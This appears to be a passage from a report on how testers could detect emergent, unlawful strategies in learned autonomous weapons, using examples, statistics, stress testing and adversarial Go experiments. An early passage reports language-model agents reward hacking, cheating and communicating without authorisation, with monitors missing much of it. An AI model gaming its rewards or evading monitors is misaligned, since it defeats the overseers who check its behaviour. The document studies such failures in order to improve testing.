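These agents are an imperfect comparison for weapons because they were language models that wrote out their reasoning, which investigators could read to find a motive. A munition trained in simulated battles may produce no such text, so testers would have to infer any strategy from where it flies and what it hits. It would be less likely to falsify its records, though, since its learned policy probably contains nothing about records or graders.

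### Has any fielded weapon produced such a strategy?

The most widely repeated example is a thought experiment. In 2023 a U.S. Air Force colonel told a conference in London about a drone that earned points in a simulation for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, the drone killed its operator for vetoing a strike and, after engineers penalised that, destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes. News outlets reported this as a real test, but the colonel then explained that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had not run such a simulation. The scenario is a plausible case of specification gaming, but because nobody trained the drone, there was no strategy to detect and the story is not evidence that testing works or fails.

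Real weapons have chosen their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report of a one-off Ukrainian test near Bakhmut two years earlier. The operators sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones killed two Russian soldiers. However troubling, this is what the operators had asked for. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) infers from battlefield behaviour that Russia's V2U drones select targets independently and coordinate in groups using visual markings. The markings suggest that the designers planned for coordination. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves when to strike. The product is designed to let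 drones do this, so the makers probably devised the method, even though the drones chose the moment.

None of these reports describes a tactic that surprised the people who built the weapon, and there appears to be no public record of a fielded weapon producing an emergent engagement strategy. One likely reason is that few fielded weapons have learned tactics. Until recently, the forces in Ukraine used machine vision at scale only to keep a drone on a target that a person had already selected. Training a system to recognise trucks in pictures can produce strange errors, but it leaves much less room for unexpected strategies than training it in a simulated campaign does.

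Another possible reason is that outsiders cannot recognize an unexpected strategy. A witness to one explosion does not know what the developers expected or what the same weapon does elsewhere. Investigators can sometimes recover a computer from the wreckage, but a tactic that exists only in the model's weights would be hard to find. The developers might find it by comparing many strikes, but they would have little reason to publish the result.

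### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular filling station. Once close, it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. An AI expert at CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

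The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly good but comes from one side of the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, that the group of about six emitted no radio signals, and that investigators found commercial minicomputers inside. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Russia had not publicly acknowledged the strike when Gizmodo published *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

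Both the strike and the fuel-lorry example involve a filling station, but in the strike people chose the station and trained the drone to look for propane tanks. The drone apparently crashed before doing what they wanted. An emergent strategy serves the training objective, at least as written, and it is hard to think of an objective for this weapon that crashing into a wall would serve. The munitions in the example hit the lorry at the station and would do so again the next day, whereas the public facts here describe one collision, which suggests a navigation failure. A drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", which fits learned recognition better than learned tactics.

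A learned tactic would become a serious possibility if many drones of this type had abandoned fuel tanks for some other target without being trained to. Ukraine reports that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so Russia's developers may have the flight data to check. Ukrainian investigators could read the terrain images and target types stored in the drone because its computer was not encrypted. They learned what the drone looked for, but not necessarily how it would behave in a different situation.

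Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that weapons using machine learning can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, and links this claim to the hide-and-seek paper. That paper supports the general claim. He also discusses the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia deaths, but neither attack is an example of such behaviour. His other objection, that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", applies whether or not the drone had learned anything unexpected. So does the complaint of local air-defence officials that Russia aims these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps. A reviewer could find that targeting problem in the mission plan without running any trials.

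### Why these cases do not give a detection rate

Nobody can calculate the share of unexpected strategies that testers caught before release, or detection rate, for any of these systems, because nobody knows how many such strategies existed. A strategy that no one noticed does not get into a paper or an incident report, so if a developer has found ten strategies, they could be all of them or a tenth of them. Some flaws in strong Go programs, for instance, came to light only when researchers trained an opponent to look for them.

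The first number is also incomplete, because developers who find a crude shortcut in a routine check on the first day are likely to fix it and publish nothing. OpenAI describes most reward hacks as simple shortcuts and says it has invested significantly in finding and patching them. Published cases are therefore more likely to involve strategies that scored well but looked odd, which a person can notice but a metric tends to miss. For this reason, hide-and-seek and AlphaDogfight don't show that people are generally better at detection than metrics.

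OpenAI's investigation partly shows what a developer can miss. After the incident, the company used what it had learned to improve its monitors and re-examined earlier training. It found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that the training had then reinforced it. Severe forms of unauthorised communication had also increased. The behaviour had been present in the training data for months, but the company needed a better idea of what to look for to find it reliably. The original monitors evidently missed some of it, but the second search cannot show how much, because it was tuned to the kinds of behaviour that had already caused trouble.

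Two teams could independently test the same learned policy and roughly estimate how many unexpected strategies they had both missed. Suppose the first team finds ten, the second finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team has found four of the first team's ten, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of the strategies the first team missed, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

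The estimate depends on the teams having different blind spots. If both tested the loitering munitions in a simulator without motorists, neither would recognise the danger of the lorry tactic. If their lists of other problems were identical, the calculation would put the number of missed strategies at zero.

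## How many trials would it take to see a rare strategy?

If a weapon uses a tactic once in every N engagements, testers need about 3N trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A tactic that appears once in 1,000 engagements takes about 3,000 trials, and one that appears once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A simulator can easily run that many, but the rule only works if the trials resemble real combat and someone recognises the tactic when it appears. Both conditions are hard to meet.

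### Covering combinations of conditions

Scenario coverage is the share of the situations a weapon may meet in service that its tests have sampled. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists what can vary: weather, terrain, background clutter such as vehicles and pedestrians, enemy actions, and the number and roles of friendly forces. It puts the number of possible combinations in the range of "billions to trillions". Coverage matters less for a weapon with a human operator, who notices the conditions and adjusts. The guidebook adds that machine-learning components may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts their outputs. Testers can fire a shell at two ranges and calculate what happens in between, but they can't safely do the same with a learned policy.

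Even a simplified description of an engagement allows too many combinations to test in live flights. Suppose the testers of the loitering munitions describe each engagement by ten factors, such as the weather, the time of day, the number of launchers and the number of motorists at the nearest filling station, and allow five levels for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Trying each one once would take 113 days in a simulator that ran one engagement per second, and more than 26,000 years in live flights at one per day.

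Software testers often settle for covering every combination of a few factors at a time. Any two factors have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of levels, and one trial can include only one of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 trials. For three factors the minimum is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The numbers stay small because each trial sets all ten factors at once, so it covers one pair of levels for each of the 45 pairs of factors.

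With ten factors, no design quite reaches these minimums. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) tabulated the best limits then known. In each range below, the upper figure is the size of an existing design, and no design can be smaller than the lower figure.

| Testers cover every combination of | Minimum by simple counting | Smallest design for ten factors |
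|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 25 | 29 to 36 trials |
| Three factors | 125 | 145 to 185 trials |
| Four factors | 625 | 725 to 1,245 trials |
| Five factors | 3,125 | 3,625 to 8,169 trials |
| All ten factors | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 trials |

The case for stopping at three or four factors comes from studies of ordinary software. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), a guide from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that a single input value triggered 67 per cent of the failures in one NASA application. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93 per cent, and up to three for 98 per cent. In every application studied, combinations of four to six values were enough to trigger all known failures. If weapons followed the same pattern, about a thousand well-chosen trials would expose most of their problems.

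The findings of those studies probably do not extend to learned policies. The programs studied consisted of written instructions, and a fault in such a program often appears only when two or three conditions occur together, such as low pressure and high volume. A learned policy can combine all its inputs in every decision, so there is no obvious reason for its odd tactics to depend on only a few of them. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends combinatorial test designs for image-recognition networks but warns that a fault may need more factors than the design covers, which is why testers usually add random sampling. A 36-trial design that covers every pair of settings can include at most 36 of the 625 ways of setting any four factors, or less than 6 per cent.

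The design guarantees that each chosen combination occurs at least once, but not that the weapon will show its tactic when it does. If the munitions strike a crowded station half the time in some situation, a single trial has an even chance of missing the tactic. Testers must also divide continuous quantities such as distance into levels, as NIST points out, and a tactic that depends on a lorry being 70 metres from the pumps may not appear in trials at 0, 50 and 100 metres.

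The list of factors is a more serious limit. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a test set, so the percentage depends on which factors somebody chose to list. If nobody lists motorists as a factor, testers can report 100 per cent coverage without simulating any. Reviewers should therefore ask for the list before looking at the percentage.

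### What a clean record proves

Covering designs also don't measure how often a weapon will do something in service, because they may include as many trials in blizzards as in clear weather. To estimate that frequency, testers need to draw their trials at random from the conditions they expect in service.

Suppose the developers in the fuel-lorry example have added motorists to the simulation, penalised their deaths and retrained the munitions, which now mostly attack launchers. Testers run 3,000 randomly drawn engagements and see no unlawful attack. Let p be the chance of an unlawful attack in any one engagement. The chance of seeing no unlawful attack is then 1 − p in one engagement and (1 − p)ⁿ in n independent engagements.

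The testers want to find the largest p that would still give them a clean record with a probability of, say, 5 per cent, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would make a clean record less likely, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no more than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

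For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the armed forces then use the munitions in 5,000 engagements, those trials are compatible with an average of up to five unlawful attacks. The true number may be zero, but the trials can't establish that. To bring the bound below one expected attack in 5,000 engagements, the testers would need more than 15,000 clean trials, which is three times the number of planned engagements.

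Testers need about 30,000 trials with no unlawful attacks to bound the rate at 1 in 10,000. The original 3,000 trials have only a 26 per cent chance of including a tactic that rare even once. If one unlawful attack occurs during the trials and the testers leave the weapon unchanged, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same bound. If the developers retrain the munitions to remove the problem, the result is a new learned policy, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

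The classic statements of this problem concern aircraft and cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testing one copy for that long would take over 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also considered repairing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement. For one program whose failure rate had fallen steeply over its first six repairs, they calculated that reaching the target would take 23 repairs and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

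Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. They concluded that developers cannot "simply drive their way to safety", although a few million miles could establish the rates of crashes and injuries, which are much more common.

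Kalra and Paddock's distinction between deaths and crashes suggests that testing can settle questions about frequent behaviour but becomes impractical as the behaviour gets rarer. Nobody is likely to demand a failure rate of one in a billion from a loitering munition, and Article 36 sets no acceptable rate. Measuring a rate takes many more trials than showing that it is below a limit. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring an unlawful-attack rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20 per cent would take about 960,000 trials.

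The number of trials needed also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock report that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for components. At that level, about 7,000 clean trials would be enough to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who saw only the claim would not know that the testers had run less than a quarter of the trials needed for 95 per cent confidence.

One objection to these calculations is that they ignore what people knew before the trials. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, so the realistic question is how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Good engineering evidence could indeed reduce the number of trials a reviewer needs. It helps less with emergent strategies, because in the first version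 the engineers were wrongly confident that the munitions would hunt launchers.

### Estimating the tactics nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to one kind of event that the testers have defined in advance. Testers can also estimate how likely the next engagement is to show a kind of tactic they have never seen before. The estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the Second World War, is the number of kinds of tactic seen exactly once divided by the number of trials.

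Suppose the testers sort the 3,000 recordings by the main tactic in each. Diving straight at a launcher appears 1,900 times and waiting at a road junction 400 times. A few dozen other tactics are less common, and twelve of them appear exactly once. Since the trials were independent, each of the 3,000 was equally likely to come last. The last trial would have shown a new tactic only if it was one of those twelve. The chance of that is 12/3,000, or 0.4 per cent, and the chance that the next trial will show a new tactic is about the same.

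Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this estimate into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to judge how much of a forest's wildlife their samples have missed. It needs only the sample, so testers don't have to know how many tactics exist or how common each one is. With only twelve single sightings, though, the estimate is imprecise, because a second set of 3,000 trials could easily give eight or sixteen.

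At a rate of 0.4 per cent, about 20 of 5,000 fielded engagements would show a tactic absent from the tests. These could involve 20 different tactics or the same one 20 times. Many could be harmless, such as an unusual approach route to an ordinary launcher.

So for the same 5,000 engagements, the testers have a cautious upper limit of about 5 unlawful attacks and a best guess of about 20 engagements with unfamiliar tactics, whether lawful or unlawful. The two figures are compatible, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), also by Böhme, connects them. If no error has appeared in testing, the first error will be a new kind of event, so the estimated chance of seeing anything new is also a ceiling on the chance of seeing an error. Here that ceiling is 0.4 per cent, which is looser than the 0.1 per cent given by the rule of three.

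The second figure is useful to a reviewer because it points to specific trials to check. The twelve strategies seen only once are on file, and a lawyer could watch them in an afternoon. If one shows a munition diving at a lorry beside a school, the trials had already produced a problematic strategy, and the 0.1 per cent bound, which assumed they had not, was wrong.

Neither figure would have revealed the original lorry tactic. The first version of the munitions routinely waited over filling stations, so the tactic would have appeared in hundreds of recordings and added nothing to the count of single sightings. Because the simulation contained no motorists, testers would also have counted every strike as lawful. They could have reported 3,000 clean trials and a bound of 0.1 per cent for a weapon that attacked filling stations every day. More trials would only have produced more recordings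 of the same tactic.

### When the assumptions fail

Both calculations assume the trials are independent. Simulated engagements often aren't, because detailed maps are expensive to build, so testers reuse them. If the 3,000 trials consist of 100 runs on each of 30 maps, and the dangerous tactic depends on a feature of the map, such as a station beside a narrow bridge, the testers have effectively sampled only 30 cases. The bound is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

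Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that it was not clear there were any proven methods for testing these less predictable, more adaptable systems. He said that the same test may give different results when repeated, that the test environment may differ from the place of use, and that changes to the data or algorithms after deployment may change the system's behaviour. Varying results are not a serious problem for these calculations, because the rule of three was made for chance events and works for a munition that strikes only sometimes, as long as the probability of a strike stays the same.

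The rate will stay the same only if the test conditions occur about as often in the war as they did in the trials, which the enemy can partly control. Suppose the retrained munitions still make an unlawful attack in 1 of every 20 engagements in which a launcher hides beside a filling station. If the testers expect this situation in 1 engagement out of 1,000, the overall rate is 1 in 20,000, and there is an 86 per cent chance that all 3,000 trials will pass without an unlawful attack. Then the enemy notices that launchers survive longer beside filling stations and moves more of them there, until half of all engagements are of this kind. The rate rises to 1 in 40, or 125 unlawful attacks in 5,000 engagements, even though the munitions have not changed and the testers calculated their limit of five correctly.

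Testers can guard against changes they foresee. If they choose five kinds of hiding place and run 3,000 trials for each, 15,000 in all, they get a separate bound for each kind, and the enemy gains little by moving from one to another. These bounds don't help if the enemy thinks of a sixth. The weapon's own users can cause the same problem by finding new uses for it. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which was built for static targets such as buildings, but which crews later worked out how to use against moving vehicles. The department expects autonomous weapons to need similar adaptations. It also warns that test results are only a snapshot if a weapon keeps learning in service, so a bound calculated for the tested version may not apply to the one in use a month later.

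Another weakness of the Good–Turing estimate is that it depends on what the testers count as one tactic. If they treat a strike by day and the same strike by night as different tactics, they will find more single sightings and estimate a higher chance of surprise. If they distinguish every flight path, all 3,000 engagements are unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. If they use one category called "attacks a vehicle", there are no single sightings and the estimate is zero. A sensible scheme would separate tactics wherever the law might treat them differently, for instance by recording who was near the target. The testers should fix the scheme before they see the results, because otherwise they could lower the estimate by merging categories.

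### Does simulation make trials cheap?

Computers can run these trials in simulation. The hide-and-seek agents described earlier played hundreds of millions of rounds, far more than 30,000, and the Department of Defense says that faster-than-real-time simulation can examine a system "over trillions of scenarios". If the number of runs is the only concern, simulation is a good answer, and a developer who claims that 30,000 simulated trials would be unaffordable deserves some scepticism.

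In considering accelerated testing, Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, so a test often takes much longer than the program takes to run. If a lawyer spends five minutes on each recording, reviewing 30,000 engagements takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and reviewing a trillion would be impossible.

Large simulations therefore need an automatic pass criterion, a rule for deciding whether a recorded behaviour is acceptable. NIST calls the need to know the correct result for each test the "most glaring" difficulty in its field. Some criteria are easy to automate. For example, a program can flag every strike with a simulated civilian within 50 metres, which would have exposed the lorry tactic at once if the simulation had contained civilians. Proportionality is harder to automate because the program would also need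 a value for each strike's military advantage, which people would have to agree on beforehand. A sensible compromise is for the program to flag the obvious cases and for lawyers to watch those, any behaviour seen only once, and a random sample of the rest.

The Department of Defense says that testing very many situations also requires simplifying assumptions that reduce accuracy, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many situations. It says the number of possible interactions between an autonomous system and the world "effectively prohibits comprehensive system testing". Its solution is for testers to run large batches of simulations, use them to select the most informative conditions, and try those in more realistic tests. If the realistic tests disagree with the simulation, testers repair the simulation and run the batch again.

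This is a reasonable use of money, but the selection step could hide an emergent strategy. The guidebook advises against spending expensive tests on conditions where the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily, because they yield little useful evidence. By the developers' score, the original munitions succeeded easily at filling stations, so testers who applied this advice to that score would have dropped filling stations from the live trials, where someone seeing a real forecourt might have thought about motorists. Testers could avoid this by keeping a few easy successes in the live programme or by deliberately searching for unlawful behaviour. A deliberate search may find such behaviour in far fewer trials, but it does not measure how often the behaviour occurs.

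Live trials remain few. Thirty flights without an unlawful attack support an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the rate of such attacks, and 300 support a bound of about 1 per cent. A claim that the munitions attack unlawfully in fewer than 1 in 10,000 engagements would therefore rest almost entirely on the simulated trials, and its reliability would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

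## Which methods find strategies that scripted tests miss, and would reviewers recognise them?

Reviewers can detect an unlawful strategy before fielding only if testers get the weapon to use it in a trial and reviewers then recognise that it is unacceptable. The chance of detection is the chance that the strategy appears in a trial multiplied by the chance that reviewers recognise it once it is recorded.

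In an invented example, scripted tests, in which people write each scenario in advance, elicit an unlawful strategy 25 per cent of the time. Directed search, in which a program looks for scenarios that cause problems, elicits it 75 per cent of the time. If reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the unlawful strategies that appear, they detect the strategy 20 per cent of the time with scripted tests (0.25 × 0.80) and 60 per cent of the time with directed search (0.75 × 0.80).

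On these figures, even reviewers who recognised every unlawful strategy they were shown would raise detection by scripted tests only from 20 to 25 per cent. Out of 100 unlawful strategies, scripted tests miss 80, of which 75 never appear and 5 appear but are approved. Directed search misses 40, but more of these are mistakes by the State's reviewers, who in 15 cases had a recording of the strategy and approved it.

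Using the same recognition rate for both methods probably overstates the advantage of directed search, which may produce thousands of strange recordings for tired reviewers to watch. If its recognition rate fell to about 27 per cent, directed search would do no better than scripted tests.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents a framework for finding the most likely path to a failure in simulation, and applies it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the procedure. A program called the solver chooses what the surroundings do next, such as where a pedestrian steps. The simulator carries out that choice, lets the system under test respond, and reports how probable the choice was and whether a failure has occurred. A reward function turns these into a score, which the solver uses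 to learn, by reinforcement learning, to make choices that score better as the cycle repeats.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) expresses the aim as a formula:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

Each s is a state of the simulation, each a is one of the solver's choices, and E is the set of states that testers count as failures. The solver searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in E.

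Suppose the developers of the loitering munitions have added motorists to their simulation, and the testers define E as any strike with a civilian within 50 metres. E could occur if a motorist on an empty road makes three unlikely moves in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and ends up under a diving munition. That sequence has a probability of one in a million. E could also occur if a lorry stops at a filling station (probability 0.3) while motorists are queueing there (0.5), which has a probability of 0.15. The solver moves towards the second sequence, which scores far higher and would also kill more people in service.

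The solver needs no access to the weapon's inner workings, so a State can use it even if its supplier won't share them. But it needs a simulator that a program can control, estimates of how probable each event is, and a definition of E. If the testers didn't think to include strikes near civilians in E, or the simulation contains no civilians, the solver may not report the lorry tactic however long it runs. The method's developers had a similar problem with cars, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) lists more realistic pedestrian models and a tighter definition of the events sought as future work.

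Even with a good definition, the results can be disappointing. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find unavoidable failures, and to find the same types repeatedly. For the munitions, this could mean a thousand recordings of motorists running into the blast area half a second before impact. Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the search procedure and found a wider range of failures. Munition testers could similarly reward the solver only for failures in which the munition still had time to break off.

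Accurate simulators are also slow, so Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for failures in a crude simulator first. They then use each failure as a demonstration to train a solver to reproduce it in the accurate simulator. This took significantly fewer steps in the accurate simulator than searching there from the start. The method could miss some emergent strategies, though, because a failure that the crude simulator cannot represent never becomes a demonstration. If the crude version is the one without motorists, the solver may not find strategies that use the motorists in the accurate version.

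Lee also describes a variant that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. After retraining, testers could use it to run the old and new learned policies through the same events and search for cases in which only the new one strikes near civilians.

### Trained adversaries and the Go experiments

Testers can also train a second learned policy solely to make the first one fail. The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics chip, and it played far better than any human.

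Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary began with random weights and first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, the team matched it against a stronger version or let KataGo look further ahead. When the adversary planned its moves, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

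After about 20 chip-days of training, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, an adversary was winning 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and repeated the training. The next adversary instead led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. With less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation, it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and it still won 72 per cent when KataGo took ten million search steps per move.

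Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so each had found a particular flaw in KataGo rather than become good at Go. An evaluator who watched KataGo play professionals could easily have missed both flaws. Human experts have since learned the ring attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. For the first, KataGo's developer had begun adding hand-written examples of the ring attack to the program's practice games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused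 the weakness.

| Defence | New attack | Program's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 version | Program needlessly gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written examples, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
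| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, as the 4 per cent figure shows, and each worked well against the attacks it had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier adversaries. But no defence held against all the new attacks, and most of the reliable new ones were variations on the ring that a human would easily see through. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against opponents that play as it does has little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge.

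The same thing could happen to a repaired weapon. If the developers train the munitions to stop attacking lorries at filling stations, rerun the trials that exposed the tactic, and find no more such strikes, they have shown only that the repair works in the case they knew about. The munitions may still attack the same lorries in a ferry queue. To check for this, testers would have to search again from the beginning, and searching takes more computation than repairing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

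An adversary's failure to find a weakness is also weak evidence of safety. In several rounds KataGo appeared to resist attack well, but the last adversary in the series beat all of those versions too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had probably become stuck during training. When testers report no weaknesses, a reviewer should therefore ask how many adversaries they trained, from what starting points, and with how much computation.

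The comparison with weapons has limits. The ring attack exploited a weakness in KataGo, whereas the munitions use the lorry tactic without an enemy prompting them. An adversary could still help find the tactic if testers let it control where lorries stop and people stand, and rewarded it whenever a munition struck near civilians. Go also has exact rules for who has won, which makes the adversary's reward easy to write. The team could run KataGo as often as it liked, whereas a State buying a weapon would need a contract allowing it to do the same with the weapon's software.

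The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends adversarial testing but warns that the assumptions about enemy behaviour may be wrong. Giving the test adversary too few options would be just as damaging. If it can move only launchers and decoys, testers will learn a lot about how the system handles camouflage but won't learn how it responds to motorists.

### Searching for novelty, outliers and boundaries

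Some searches, such as those that reward novelty, do not need a definition of failure. A program keeps an archive of the behaviours it has seen and scores each new trial by how much the weapon's behaviour differs from the most similar ones in the archive. It then varies the high-scoring scenarios and runs the new versions. Waiting over a filling station is quite unlike diving at a launcher, so this search would probably record the lorry tactic early, even if no tester had thought of it.

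Differences between engagements are hard to measure. If the program describes each engagement only by flight path and target, it treats a strike at a deserted station and a strike at a crowded one as the same behaviour, and may keep only one. Most of the behaviours it keeps will be harmless, because the score doesn't measure harm. The search therefore finds more strategies but makes the harmful ones somewhat harder for reviewers to recognise.

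Outlier tools look for results far from the usual pattern. According to the Department of Defense, they typically use statistics such as the z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a result and the average. Suppose the munitions circle for an average of 4 minutes before attacking, with a standard deviation of 1 minute. A 9-minute wait over a filling station has a z-score of 5, and any such tool would flag it.

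The lorry tactic was routine, though. If 40 per cent of the engagements involve waits of about 9 minutes and the rest involve waits of about 4, the average rises to 6 minutes and the standard deviation to about 2.6. A 9-minute wait now has a z-score of about 1.1, which is unremarkable. An outlier tool is good at finding a weapon's rare lapses, but it is less likely to flag a strategy the more often the weapon uses it.

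Boundary search has a better chance of finding a routine tactic. It looks for conditions where a small change in the scenario greatly changes what the weapon does, and concentrates further trials there. Suppose 5 per cent of the munitions attack a certain lorry when it is moving, and 90 per cent attack it once it has stopped at a station. That jump would lead an attentive tester to ask what is special about stations. The Department of Defense notes that these tools need sufficiently representative models and simulations. Testers must also have chosen "type of target" as an output to measure, because a tool that tracked only launches prevented might show a smooth improvement.

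The guidebook also covers automatic domain randomization, in which a program generates test scenarios by varying conditions such as lighting, terrain and sensor noise. These scenarios are far more varied than people could write by hand, but testers still choose which conditions vary and within what ranges.

### Hazard analysis

A team can look for some of these omissions before running any trials by using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for working out how a system could cause harm even when all its parts work as designed. The Department of Defense describes four steps, which the team could apply to the munitions as follows.

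1. The team defines the losses it wants to prevent, such as excessive civilian deaths, and the hazards that lead to them, such as a munition diving at a target with civilians around it.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and with what feedback. The commander sets the area and time of launch, the learned policy picks the target, and the sensors report what is on the ground. At this point someone might ask whether the sensors report people at all.
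3. It lists the control actions that could be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because the controller omits it, because the controller takes it, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. "Dives at a lorry while people are standing beside it" belongs on this list. So does "dives while the lorry is at the station, when it could have waited for the open road".
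4. It works out how each unsafe action could come about. For the dive at the station, one answer is that the training simulation contained no people, so the learned policy had no reason to avoid them.

The guidebook describes a case in which experts applied STPA, a method that consists largely of diagrams and discussion, to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues before the flight tests, including ambiguous procedures for handing control between human and machine. The findings led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The case concerns the safety of test flights, however, and doesn't show how well STPA would anticipate unlawful targeting.

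STPA has no direct way to estimate how likely a problem is, and the department warns that the quality of the results may vary widely with the people taking part. It also doesn't elicit strategies in the strict sense. A good team would probably write down that a munition might strike a lorry among civilians, but it might never guess that the munitions had learned to wait for lorries at stations. STPA is mainly useful for preparing the searches, because its list of unsafe actions supplies E for adaptive stress testing and its control diagram shows what the simulator has to contain. Doing this analysis first takes little effort compared with running 30,000 simulated engagements that leave out the people at risk.

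### Formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a written specification. The proof covers every state in a model of the system, whereas trials only sample the system's behaviour. The Department of Defense lists several techniques, including model checking, in which engineers build a finite model of the system and a program checks whether the model has the required property. The department warns that verification becomes expensive for large systems and may not suit those that interact with the physical world in complex ways.

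A learned policy with millions of weights is a poor candidate for formal proof, but engineers can put a small conventional program between it and the munition's controls. This program could cancel any dive when the sensors report a person within 50 metres. Because the program has few states, engineers could realistically prove that it blocks every dive command in that condition. It would then work even against tactics that nobody has discovered, which searching for tactics cannot guarantee.

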